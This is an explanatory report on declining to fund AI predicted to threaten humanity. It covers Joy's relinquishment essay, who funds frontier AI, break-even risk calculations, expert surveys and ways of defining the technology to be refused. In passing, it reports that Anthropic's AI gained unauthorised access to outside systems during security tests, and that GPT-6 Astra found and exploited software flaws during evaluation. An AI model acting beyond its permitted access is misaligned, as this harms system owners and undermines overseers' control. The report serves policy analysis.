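# Declining to Fund AI Technologies Predicted to Threaten Humanity, and Who Decides

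## What it means to decline to fund a technology

Declining to fund a technology means withholding the money, staff or computing power needed to develop it, whether permanently, for a time, or until stated conditions are met. Most such decisions are based on an expected poor return, but this report concerns those based on a prediction that the technology would endanger humanity if it worked. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make this prediction, as do some of their critics, and a number of people conclude from it that states, companies and investors should stop paying for the most capable systems. Opponents answer that nobody can define the dangerous technology in advance, that rivals would build it anyway, or that refusing would do more harm than good.

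Investors faced the question of whether to fund a technology predicted to threaten humanity unusually plainly in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before such a sale, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI that people misuse or weaponise, or that acts with a high degree of autonomy (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry in September to slow down. He said that an extra year or two, if developers used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Investors then bought $81.3 billion worth of shares,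 the largest first share sale in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much weight the warning deserves as evidence. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Either way, Anthropic had warned investors, who had to decide whether to buy. A cloud company whose customer wants a larger data centre and an engineer with a job offer face a similar decision, but they can withhold computing power or labour rather than money.

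### Joy's proposal

*Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, is the best-known argument for giving up whole lines of technology before they do harm. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, named genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included AI. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of his day. He thought this might be enough for a robot as intelligent as a person, and saw only a small step from there to robots that make improved copies of themselves.

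He worried most about technologies that could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many", so the damage from an accident or a malicious act could grow. He had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or takes down a service. An engineered organism or a molecular machine that copied itself could do damage in the physical world.

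He also argued that the new technologies would be more accessible than earlier weapons. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activities. The new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. He added that companies were developing them for profit, through a series of steps that each looked sensible on its own.

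Joy proposed what he called relinquishment: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", which for him meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected two alternatives. Emigration into space, he argued, would abandon most people and might bring the same dangers along. Defensive shields would come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. His model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so a country that develops them creates a threat to itself. Treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. For the new technologies, he wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, in commercial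 laboratories and on computer networks, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report it.

The essay is much less definite about what has to stop. Joy did not want to end genetic engineering altogether (he thought rice with built-in vitamin A was probably a good thing), and he wrote that humanity might know what to relinquish once it had agreed on where it wanted to go. Critics soon replied that relinquishment would mean giving up cures and that nobody could enforce it.

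The most capable AI systems require chips, buildings and electricity on a scale that few organisations can afford. Joy feared that knowledge alone would be enough to build dangerous technologies, so he did not expect anyone to have the control that funders now have when they refuse to pay. That control weakens once a model is finished, because the model is a computer file, as easy to copy as any of the ideas that worried him.

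### What the money buys

A current AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, and training is the process that sets them. Computers run text and other data through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Training takes computing power ("compute"), which requires specialised chips, data centres to house them, and electricity. Using the finished model also takes compute.

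A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, so older models lose the label as developers build more capable ones. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the case for refusing funding concerns superintelligence, but funders today are asked to pay for frontier models. They therefore have to judge whether funding frontier models amounts to funding superintelligence.

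Funding a model, building it and releasing it are separate acts, and one can refuse any of them. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that $2.38 billion of this went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If Anthropic released nothing new, it could in principle continue about two thirds of this spending.

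Revenue from released models does pay for building new ones, though. Out of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic kept about 85 cents after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after partners' fees and marketing too. The company treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it. An investor cannot pay for serving customers without also paying for the next model.

Some of the danger also arises before release, without any customer doing anything. Nolan reports that Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that its AI had gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the company during security tests.

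### How far a refusal can go

The mildest form of refusal is to keep a trained model but not release it to the public. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restored it in early July after reworking their safeguards. Anthropic had already released these models, but suspending access had the same effect as withholding them. By the time a developer withholds a model, somebody has already paid for the training, and the developer can reverse its decision in an afternoon.

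A party can also keep paying for or supplying a technology, but set conditions. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has refused to remove certain limits on Claude for the US Department of Defense because it objects to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Those conditions restrict how the model is used. A funder worried about what a model is capable of would want conditions that apply earlier, such as having independent evaluators work inside the company and examine each model during development. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as accepting such evaluators.

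Capping scale means setting a ceiling on the compute or money that goes into development. As a hypothetical example, Anthropic would be under a cap if it agreed to hold training and research at the level of early 2026. A cut in spending is not always a refusal to fund. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion in October, but only because other firms were late in delivering capacity. A ceiling in dollars would weaken over time, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips.

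A pause stops the work for a set period or until some condition holds. Amodei came close to promising one on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, whatever the business or political pressure. He gave no date or level of capability, and left the company to judge when its systems are safe. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that beyond the evaluators it wanted the whole industry to move together. The statement on listing day sounds firmer, but no one can know which of the two describes the company's policy until it stops a training run under that statement.

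Joy's relinquishment is the most complete form of refusal, in which nobody starts the work. The closest thing in AI to his self-copying machines is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Someone who followed Joy would not fund this at all, so their money would produce nothing that could be released, stolen or copied. But on Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, nobody can refuse in this way and also buy the company's newly issued shares.

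### Who pays for frontier AI

Most of the money comes from the revenue of a few very large companies. Amazon, Google's owner Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together put over $210 billion into capital spending (buildings, chips and other lasting equipment) in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier according to Fitzgerald. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. AI accounts for the growth, though not all of the spending goes to frontier AI, because the same data centres serve ordinary cloud customers.

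Until recently the four could cover this easily. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that they invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $498 billion. In the same months of 2025 they had $144.3 billion left over. The table combines the Turkish article's nine-month figures with the yearly plans that Fitzgerald collected and the free cash flow (operating cash left after capital spending) in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

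| Company | Invested, January–September 2026 ($ billion) | Plan for all of 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow, third quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 175.7 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 132 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 106 | 170 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 83.1 | 135–145 | −2.1 |

Companies in this position have to raise outside money to keep up the same pace. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Investors have shown that they can object, though over cost and returns rather than danger. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their quarterly results, Finance.ua reports.

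The specialised developers started with private investors' money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, a gap of about $21 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts that the *Financial Times* verified. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 alone, but its revenue from customers now nearly covers its running costs. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

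Public shareholders are the newest funders. About 956 million of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's November sale were new, so roughly $79.4 billion went to the company. Economists call the market for newly issued shares the primary market. Someone who buys one of those shares on the exchange a week later pays another shareholder, and Anthropic receives nothing. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) notes that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for private individuals. Six chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $85.7 billion in its own first public sale in June.

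Lenders and leasing firms provide a growing share of the funding. SpaceX has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), and it plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027. State funding is harder to see in these accounts. Governments pay mainly as customers, but they can also invest through sovereign wealth funds or award research grants.

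These sums suggest that a large cloud company's refusal could matter far more than a small investor's. A single small investor who stayed out of the November sale changed nothing, since demand was strong enough for Anthropic to enlarge the offering from 825 million shares and price it above the planned range. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Any of the three could do Anthropic real damage by withdrawing, though Amazon and Google would also hurt themselves, since each holds a stake worth more than $100 billion.

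The developer can refuse most directly. At Anthropic that power lies chiefly with the seven founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. But Anthropic has already signed contracts to buy or lease about $895.4 billion worth of goods and services, almost entirely computing power and the infrastructure behind it. It must pay about $69.8 billion of that within twelve months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that the company's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending. Unless the contracts allow it to withdraw, Anthropic owes the money whether or not it trains another model, and each further contract makes a later refusal more expensive.

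## How to judge whether a predicted danger justifies refusing

Since refusing grows more expensive with time, a funder has to decide early, before anyone can show that the danger is real. All it has to go on is a prediction. Advocates of refusing rarely spell out the whole argument, but it takes four premises:

1. The harm would be irreversible.
2. The prediction of the harm is credible.
3. Refusing would lower the chance of the harm.
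4. The benefits that refusing gives up are smaller than the expected harm that it prevents.

Someone who accepts all four premises should refuse. Irreversibility matters because people usually make a technology safe by using it, having accidents and correcting the design, which they can't do after extinction. A refusal is easier to undo, since a funder that declines this year can pay next year. But refusing also involves irreversible losses, because ending a pause doesn't bring back the people who died during it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which he thinks superintelligence could remove. The first premise therefore rules out trial and error, but to show that refusing is better, one has to compare the sizes of the losses.

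### The break-even sum

Suppose that a technology brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it ends in disaster, both measured against never building it. Call the chance of disaster p. Building the technology is then worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and refusing is worth zero. Refusing is better when pL exceeds (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

p > B / (B + L)

If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. The table shows how the answer changes for a technology with a 5% chance of disaster. All the numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured B or L for superintelligence.

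| Assumption | Refuse if the chance of disaster exceeds | Answer at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| L = 99B | 1% | Refuse |
| L = 9B | 10% | Build |
| L = B | 50% | Build |
| L = 99B, but refusing leaves a 5% chance of an equally bad disaster that the technology would have prevented | about 6% | Build |
| Only the remaining years of people now alive count | 97% | Build |

The simple sum assumes that the world would be safe without the technology. If that world faces some other disaster with probability q, and the technology would have prevented it, then refusing is justified only if the technology's own risk exceeds (B + qL)/(B + L), where B is the benefit and L is the loss. Someone who sees a 5% risk from AI and a 5% risk from engineered diseases, and trusts AI to remove the second risk, should go ahead even when the loss is 99 times the benefit.

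The 97% comes from Bostrom's paper. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Building it therefore raises life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk p below about 97%. In the terms above, B is 1,360 years and L is 40. The threshold depends heavily on how much medicine would extend life. If people could expect only 60 more years, it would fall to one third.

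An average can favour a gamble that few people would take. A 96% chance that everyone dies at once and a 4% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years gives an average of 56 years, which is more than 40. Bostrom offers the calculation only as a first step and also examines models in which each extra year of life counts for less. He leaves out everyone not yet born, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he concedes that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

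If future generations count, the loss from extinction includes all of their lives as well as the remaining years of people alive today, and L can easily exceed 99B. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the risk must reach 2% or 90% to justify refusing, mainly because they disagree morally about whose lives to count.

It also matters whom the decision-maker wants to benefit. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) A developer's willingness to go ahead is therefore weak evidence that the risk is acceptable to everyone else.

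Much of the early criticism of Joy argued, in effect, that B is very large. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy that self-copying technologies were feasible and dangerous, but asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the same techniques. Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written by the institute's founder, goes further. It describes ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity" and opposes relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival. The founder values knowledge and progress above survival, so no threshold could persuade someone with his values to relinquish a technology.

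Kurzweil's question is a good one to put to Joy, who wanted to limit whole fields, but it has less force against a refusal to fund the next frontier model. The benefit lost in that case is only what the model would add to existing models and ordinary medical research, and only for as long as the refusal lasts. That benefit might still be large, but listing everything technology has done for human health doesn't show that it is.

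### What a year's wait is worth

Most proposals to refuse AI are proposals to delay it, which requires a different calculation. Suppose, again for illustration, that waiting a year cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 4%, because researchers use the time to make the technology safer, but gives up 2% of B. Building now is worth 0.95B − 0.05L, and waiting is worth 0.96B − 0.04L − 0.02B. Waiting is therefore worth 0.01L − 0.01B more than building now, so it is the better choice whenever the loss L is larger than the benefit B.

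With L = 9B, building now is worth 0.50B, waiting a year is worth 0.58B, and never building is worth nothing, so the party should refuse for a year but not permanently. With L = 99B, building is worth −4B now and about −3B after a year, so the party should keep refusing at least until the risk drops below 1%. A temporary refusal is much easier to justify than a permanent one, provided the risk falls in the meantime.

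The answer depends mostly on that proviso. With L = 9B, waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.2 percentage points, which a pause won't do if nobody learns anything about safety during it. The answer also reverses if there is at least about a 1% chance that another equally bad disaster, which the technology could prevent, will strike during the year. And it reverses if only people now alive count. With Bostrom's figures, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves an average of 14 years of life per person, while 2% of B is 27 years.

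Bostrom calculates how long existing people should want to wait before launching, under many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. When the starting risk is low, they should usually launch at once. When it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and longer if people care less about the distant future. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. He finds that nobody should ever launch only when the risk is extreme and safety research makes almost no progress.

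For many of these cases, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A funder who followed this approach would pay for the training and refuse only the release. This suits dangers that appear once a model is in wide use, but not those that arise earlier, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests.

If the aim is to minimise the total risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers), waiting looks better. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each year of work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would lower this by about one percentage point. He compares this with the yearly risk from natural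 disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, using estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Together, these risks come to about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times smaller than the reduction from a year of waiting.

Other new technologies are a more serious reason for haste. McAleese adds up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers and gets a risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might prevent those disasters, so he considers this the best argument for building it sooner. But 8% spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. By his own figures, a year's delay would still reduce the overall risk, unless the other dangers are concentrated in a few years or alignment research is more than ten times slower than he supposes. He acknowledges that the one-point figure is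 very uncertain.

He also describes how waiting could raise the risk. Chips keep getting cheaper and more powerful during a pause, so more groups can afford to build a superintelligence when it ends, including groups with no money for safety staff. He calls this a hardware overhang. A pause that slowed hardware as well as training would largely avoid this problem.

### Whether refusing lowers the danger

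Both sums assume that refusing has some effect on the risk. This may be wrong because others may build what one party declines to build (the replacement effect). For some kinds of danger, a single party's caution also hardly helps, whatever its rivals intend.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, he thinks more by luck than care, and it cannot put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

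That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts. No mechanism reliably solves global cooperation problems that involve vital security interests. People's motives also vary so widely that some act from self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade, which is well short of extinction. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

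Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- "Easy nukes": the technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation. He imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough for a nuclear explosion.
- "Safe first strike": a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first survives.
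- "Worse global warming": a great many people each gain from doing a little damage, and the total is devastating.
- "Surprising strangelets": the technology has a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead because they wrongly believe it safe. (Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into their own kind.)

Bostrom concludes that one actor's extra caution may not help much if a technology makes a first strike safe, and would do basically nothing if nuclear weapons were easy to make or global warming were worse. Caution could help if a technology had a hidden flaw, but only if less careful actors did not go ahead with it.

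Developers today know of the danger and warn of it, but carry on, partly for fear of losing to one another. Bostrom's "first strike" category includes known risks that rivals run because they are competing. The danger of frontier AI escaping control fits that category better than his category of hidden flaws, which requires that the actors would go ahead even if they were well coordinated. If so, a refusal to fund reduces the danger mainly by making it easier for others to refuse as well. Once anyone can copy a dangerous model, the problem comes closer to what Bostrom calls "easy nukes", and it is too late to refuse funding.

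Kurzweil argued that refusing would make matters worse. If responsible people abandoned a broad field, the work would go underground, where terrorists and others without scruples would have a monopoly on it. This is plausible for work that needs only a small laboratory, but much less so for frontier AI as long as training takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. McAleese similarly notes that large laboratories are more visible to inspectors. But training becomes easier to hide as computing gets cheaper, so Kurzweil's objection would grow stronger over a long refusal.

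Kurzweil accepted limited relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build devices able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which such a device would have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed about how broad the relinquishment should be. The equivalent for AI would be to refuse to fund a particular capability, such as AI that improves itself, while still funding other research.

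### Changing the order instead

Bostrom thinks that giving up technology in general is hopeless. Nearly all invention everywhere would have to stop, and he would count the resulting stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. But he thinks it makes sense to give up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. Cheaper enrichment would make nuclear weapons easier to obtain, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

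His more general proposal is differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Even someone who believes that every possible technology will eventually be invented can accept this, because the order of arrival matters. A vaccine is far more useful if it exists before a disease escapes. Reordering also gives up less than relinquishing, since the delayed technology and its benefits still arrive. For a funder, this could mean moving money from larger models to outbreak monitoring or AI safety research, without deciding that nobody should build superintelligence.

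The same reasoning can also support building AI first, which McAleese calls the reordering strategy. If a safe superintelligence arrived before advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology, it could help humanity survive them. But hurrying AI leaves less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies as well, so that delaying AI doesn't mean they arrive first, though he admits that this may require more cooperation than the world can manage.

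Reordering technologies requires some idea, before they exist, of which ones are dangerous. Bostrom accepts that the plain urn gives no such idea, so he supposes that the balls differ in texture and that texture gives a clue to colour. He also supposes that elastic bands tie some balls together, so that pulling out one drags others with it. Those bands are a difficulty for AI, because the general ability that makes a model useful for designing vaccines may also make it useful for designing diseases. Reordering also does not solve a danger if adequate protection against it is unlikely ever to exist.

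*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that spreading better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If selfish actors accept larger risks than humanity should, they may use these techniques to launch systems they would otherwise have held back. Still, a funder who doubts that a refusal would stop anyone has good reason to pay for protective work, because its value does not depend on rivals agreeing to slow down.

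### Whether the prediction is credible

The calculation is only as reliable as its value of p. Nobody has well-tested equations for superintelligence, and even physicists who had such equations for their own field have got predictions of this kind wrong. Bostrom recalls that scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 their successors calculated that a new design would explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, and at most 8 million. The actual force was 15 million tons, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

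Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. Forecasters, they argued, extrapolate technical progress and forget that protesters, courts, regulators and markets will change its course. Forecasters also tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though the first step made all the others trivial. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) recall that as late as 1974 nuclear experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100.

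This is good evidence against treating any technology as unstoppable, but weak evidence against refusing to fund one. Nuclear power slowed partly because people would not have it near them and governments would not permit it. Brown and Duguid themselves say that Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells helped to prevent the futures they feared, because their warnings moved people to act. A funder who lowers p because it expects society to adapt should remember that refusals like its own may be part of that adaptation.

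Brown and Duguid were right that forecasters overlook society, but they badly underestimated AI. In 2000 they wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language or common sense of a five-year-old. People now hold long conversations with AI models and give them hours of programming work.

A more recent objection is that expert probabilities of extinction are personal judgements presented as if they were measured frequencies. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of AI on people's rights. In calculations that multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations, they write, no present injustice can matter as much. Attention and money then go to imagined catastrophes instead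 of discrimination, working conditions and the strain that data centres put on communities. They add that eroded rights and weakened democracies could themselves leave humanity unable to cooperate against a real threat.

The objection to the arithmetic is fair when L is practically infinite, because any probability above zero then justifies refusing. It does not apply to the delay calculation, where L only has to be larger than B. The conflict over attention is smaller than it looks, because refusing to pay for ever larger models would also slow the building of data centres, one of the present harms AlgorithmWatch investigates. Loi and colleagues also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable when policy can promote or avoid it, which is close to what advocates of refusing say. The objection about attention is stronger against funders who spend on distant risks and ignore present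 ones. AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously.

Surveys show how far these judgements differ, though they cannot turn them into measurements. The research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of this question beforehand. The table also includes a survey of 59 people prominent in work on existential risk and AI safety, and a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting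 events.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Existential-risk and AI safety specialists, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Nearly the same question as the AI researchers | 40–60% | 50.5% |
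| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | not given |

The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk on the subject, and the specialists chose it as a career, so neither group represents experts in general. The AI researchers are the broadest of these groups, but they know more about building AI than about how societies respond to it. Their answers also varied with the wording of the question, with between 38% and 51% giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, superforecasters put the chance of the 50-death event at 70%, higher than the experts did. But an event of that size could be an industrial accident, so the figure cannot be used as p in a calculation about extinction.

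According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported its experts' forecast as a 23% probability that AI would follow the rapid scenario. The experts had estimated that 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed that scenario. The institute has since corrected its wording.

Individual estimates differ still more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects second-hand figures that range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Amodei at 10–25%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some of these people mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of control. Experts are also uncertain about their own forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers many questions about AI progress, this uncertainty accounted for about half of the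 variation in forecasts, and differences between experts accounted for about half.

With L = 99B, the threshold is 1%. The researchers' median estimate is 5%, so a funder could think them far too pessimistic and still refuse. With L = 9B, the threshold rises to 10%, and a funder who uses the median would build, while one who uses the mean of the same answers, 16.2%, would refuse. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. A funder who can't tell which experts are right has some reason to use the mean, because it counts the minority's estimates in proportion to their number. Anyone who trusts LeCun should build in either case.

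A forecast of extinction can't be checked in time to be useful, so the only check is how well the same kinds of people have predicted nearer events. AI experts have recently underestimated progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which surveyed researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants in spring 2026 predicted how long a software task, in human expert time, an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours, and superforecasters 3.5. The institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

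Forecasts for other technologies have overestimated the pace of progress. Besides the nuclear plants that were predicted but not built, one example is self-copying nanomachines. Kurzweil wrote in 2000 that they were at least one decade away and probably more than two, and nobody has built one yet. So the recent record supports expecting AI to advance faster than the median expert predicts, but it doesn't show that forecasts generally underestimate the pace of technology.

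Experts who underestimate how soon a technology will arrive may also underestimate its danger. If safety improves with years of research, as the delay sum assumes, less of that research will be done before a technology that arrives early. Still, an expert who wrongly thought superintelligence was decades away may have been right that it would probably be safe.

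## How to define the technology being refused

A funder who decides that the danger justifies refusing must define what it will not fund. A promise not to fund "dangerous AI" is useless, because any developer can claim that its project is safe. A usable definition must let the funder check before paying whether a project is covered, since a refusal that starts once the model exists can only prevent its release. The definition must cover the dangerous systems, and it should exclude harmless ones so that the refusal doesn't give up their benefits needlessly. Developers should also not be able to escape it by renaming a project or splitting it into parts.

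People have proposed defining the refused technology by computing power, measured capability, properties such as autonomy, or purpose. None of these definitions meets all four requirements, so a funder has to choose which failure it can best tolerate.

### Why a list of technologies fails

Listing the forbidden technologies, as Joy did, fails in AI because the same technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends (dual use) and because models acquire abilities that nobody expected. Lists cause trouble even within a single science. Biologists, for example, still dispute which experiments count as gain-of-function research.

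OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model released in September, contains good examples of dual use. To judge whether Astra could help someone design a dangerous virus, OpenAI asked it to predict which variants of a virus shell, of a type researchers use to deliver gene therapies, would assemble properly. It also asked Astra to predict how mutations change a human protein, using data from a company that develops tests for drug discovery. A list of refused technologies that banned this kind of design work would ban medical research along with weapons.

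In computer security, the two uses are even harder to separate, because anyone who wants to repair a flaw has to find it first. OpenAI's experts had Astra look for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. It found them, used them to break in, and then wrote reports and patches for the software's maintainers.

Developers also don't choose a model's abilities one at a time. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, notes that training on a simple task, like predicting the next word, has produced competence at seemingly unrelated tasks. He considers it near-certain that more computing power will bring new abilities, though it is hard to predict which. Even specialists guess wrong. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it had expected that AI might need far more moves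 than people to work out each game, but Astra needed fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels.

### Computing power

One definition is based on computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but may still build and sell it.

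Aguirre instead wants a hard cap on computing power rather than capability, because computing power has been a good guide to what general-purpose models can do, auditors can count it, and the chips are scarce and expensive. He proposes one limit on the number of operations used to train any one neural network. He proposes another on how fast a network may run, because people can't supervise a system that works far faster than they do. Developers would register any planned training run above one hundredth of the training cap. This approach meets the requirement of checking before paying better than any other, since a developer has to obtain the chips before it can start.

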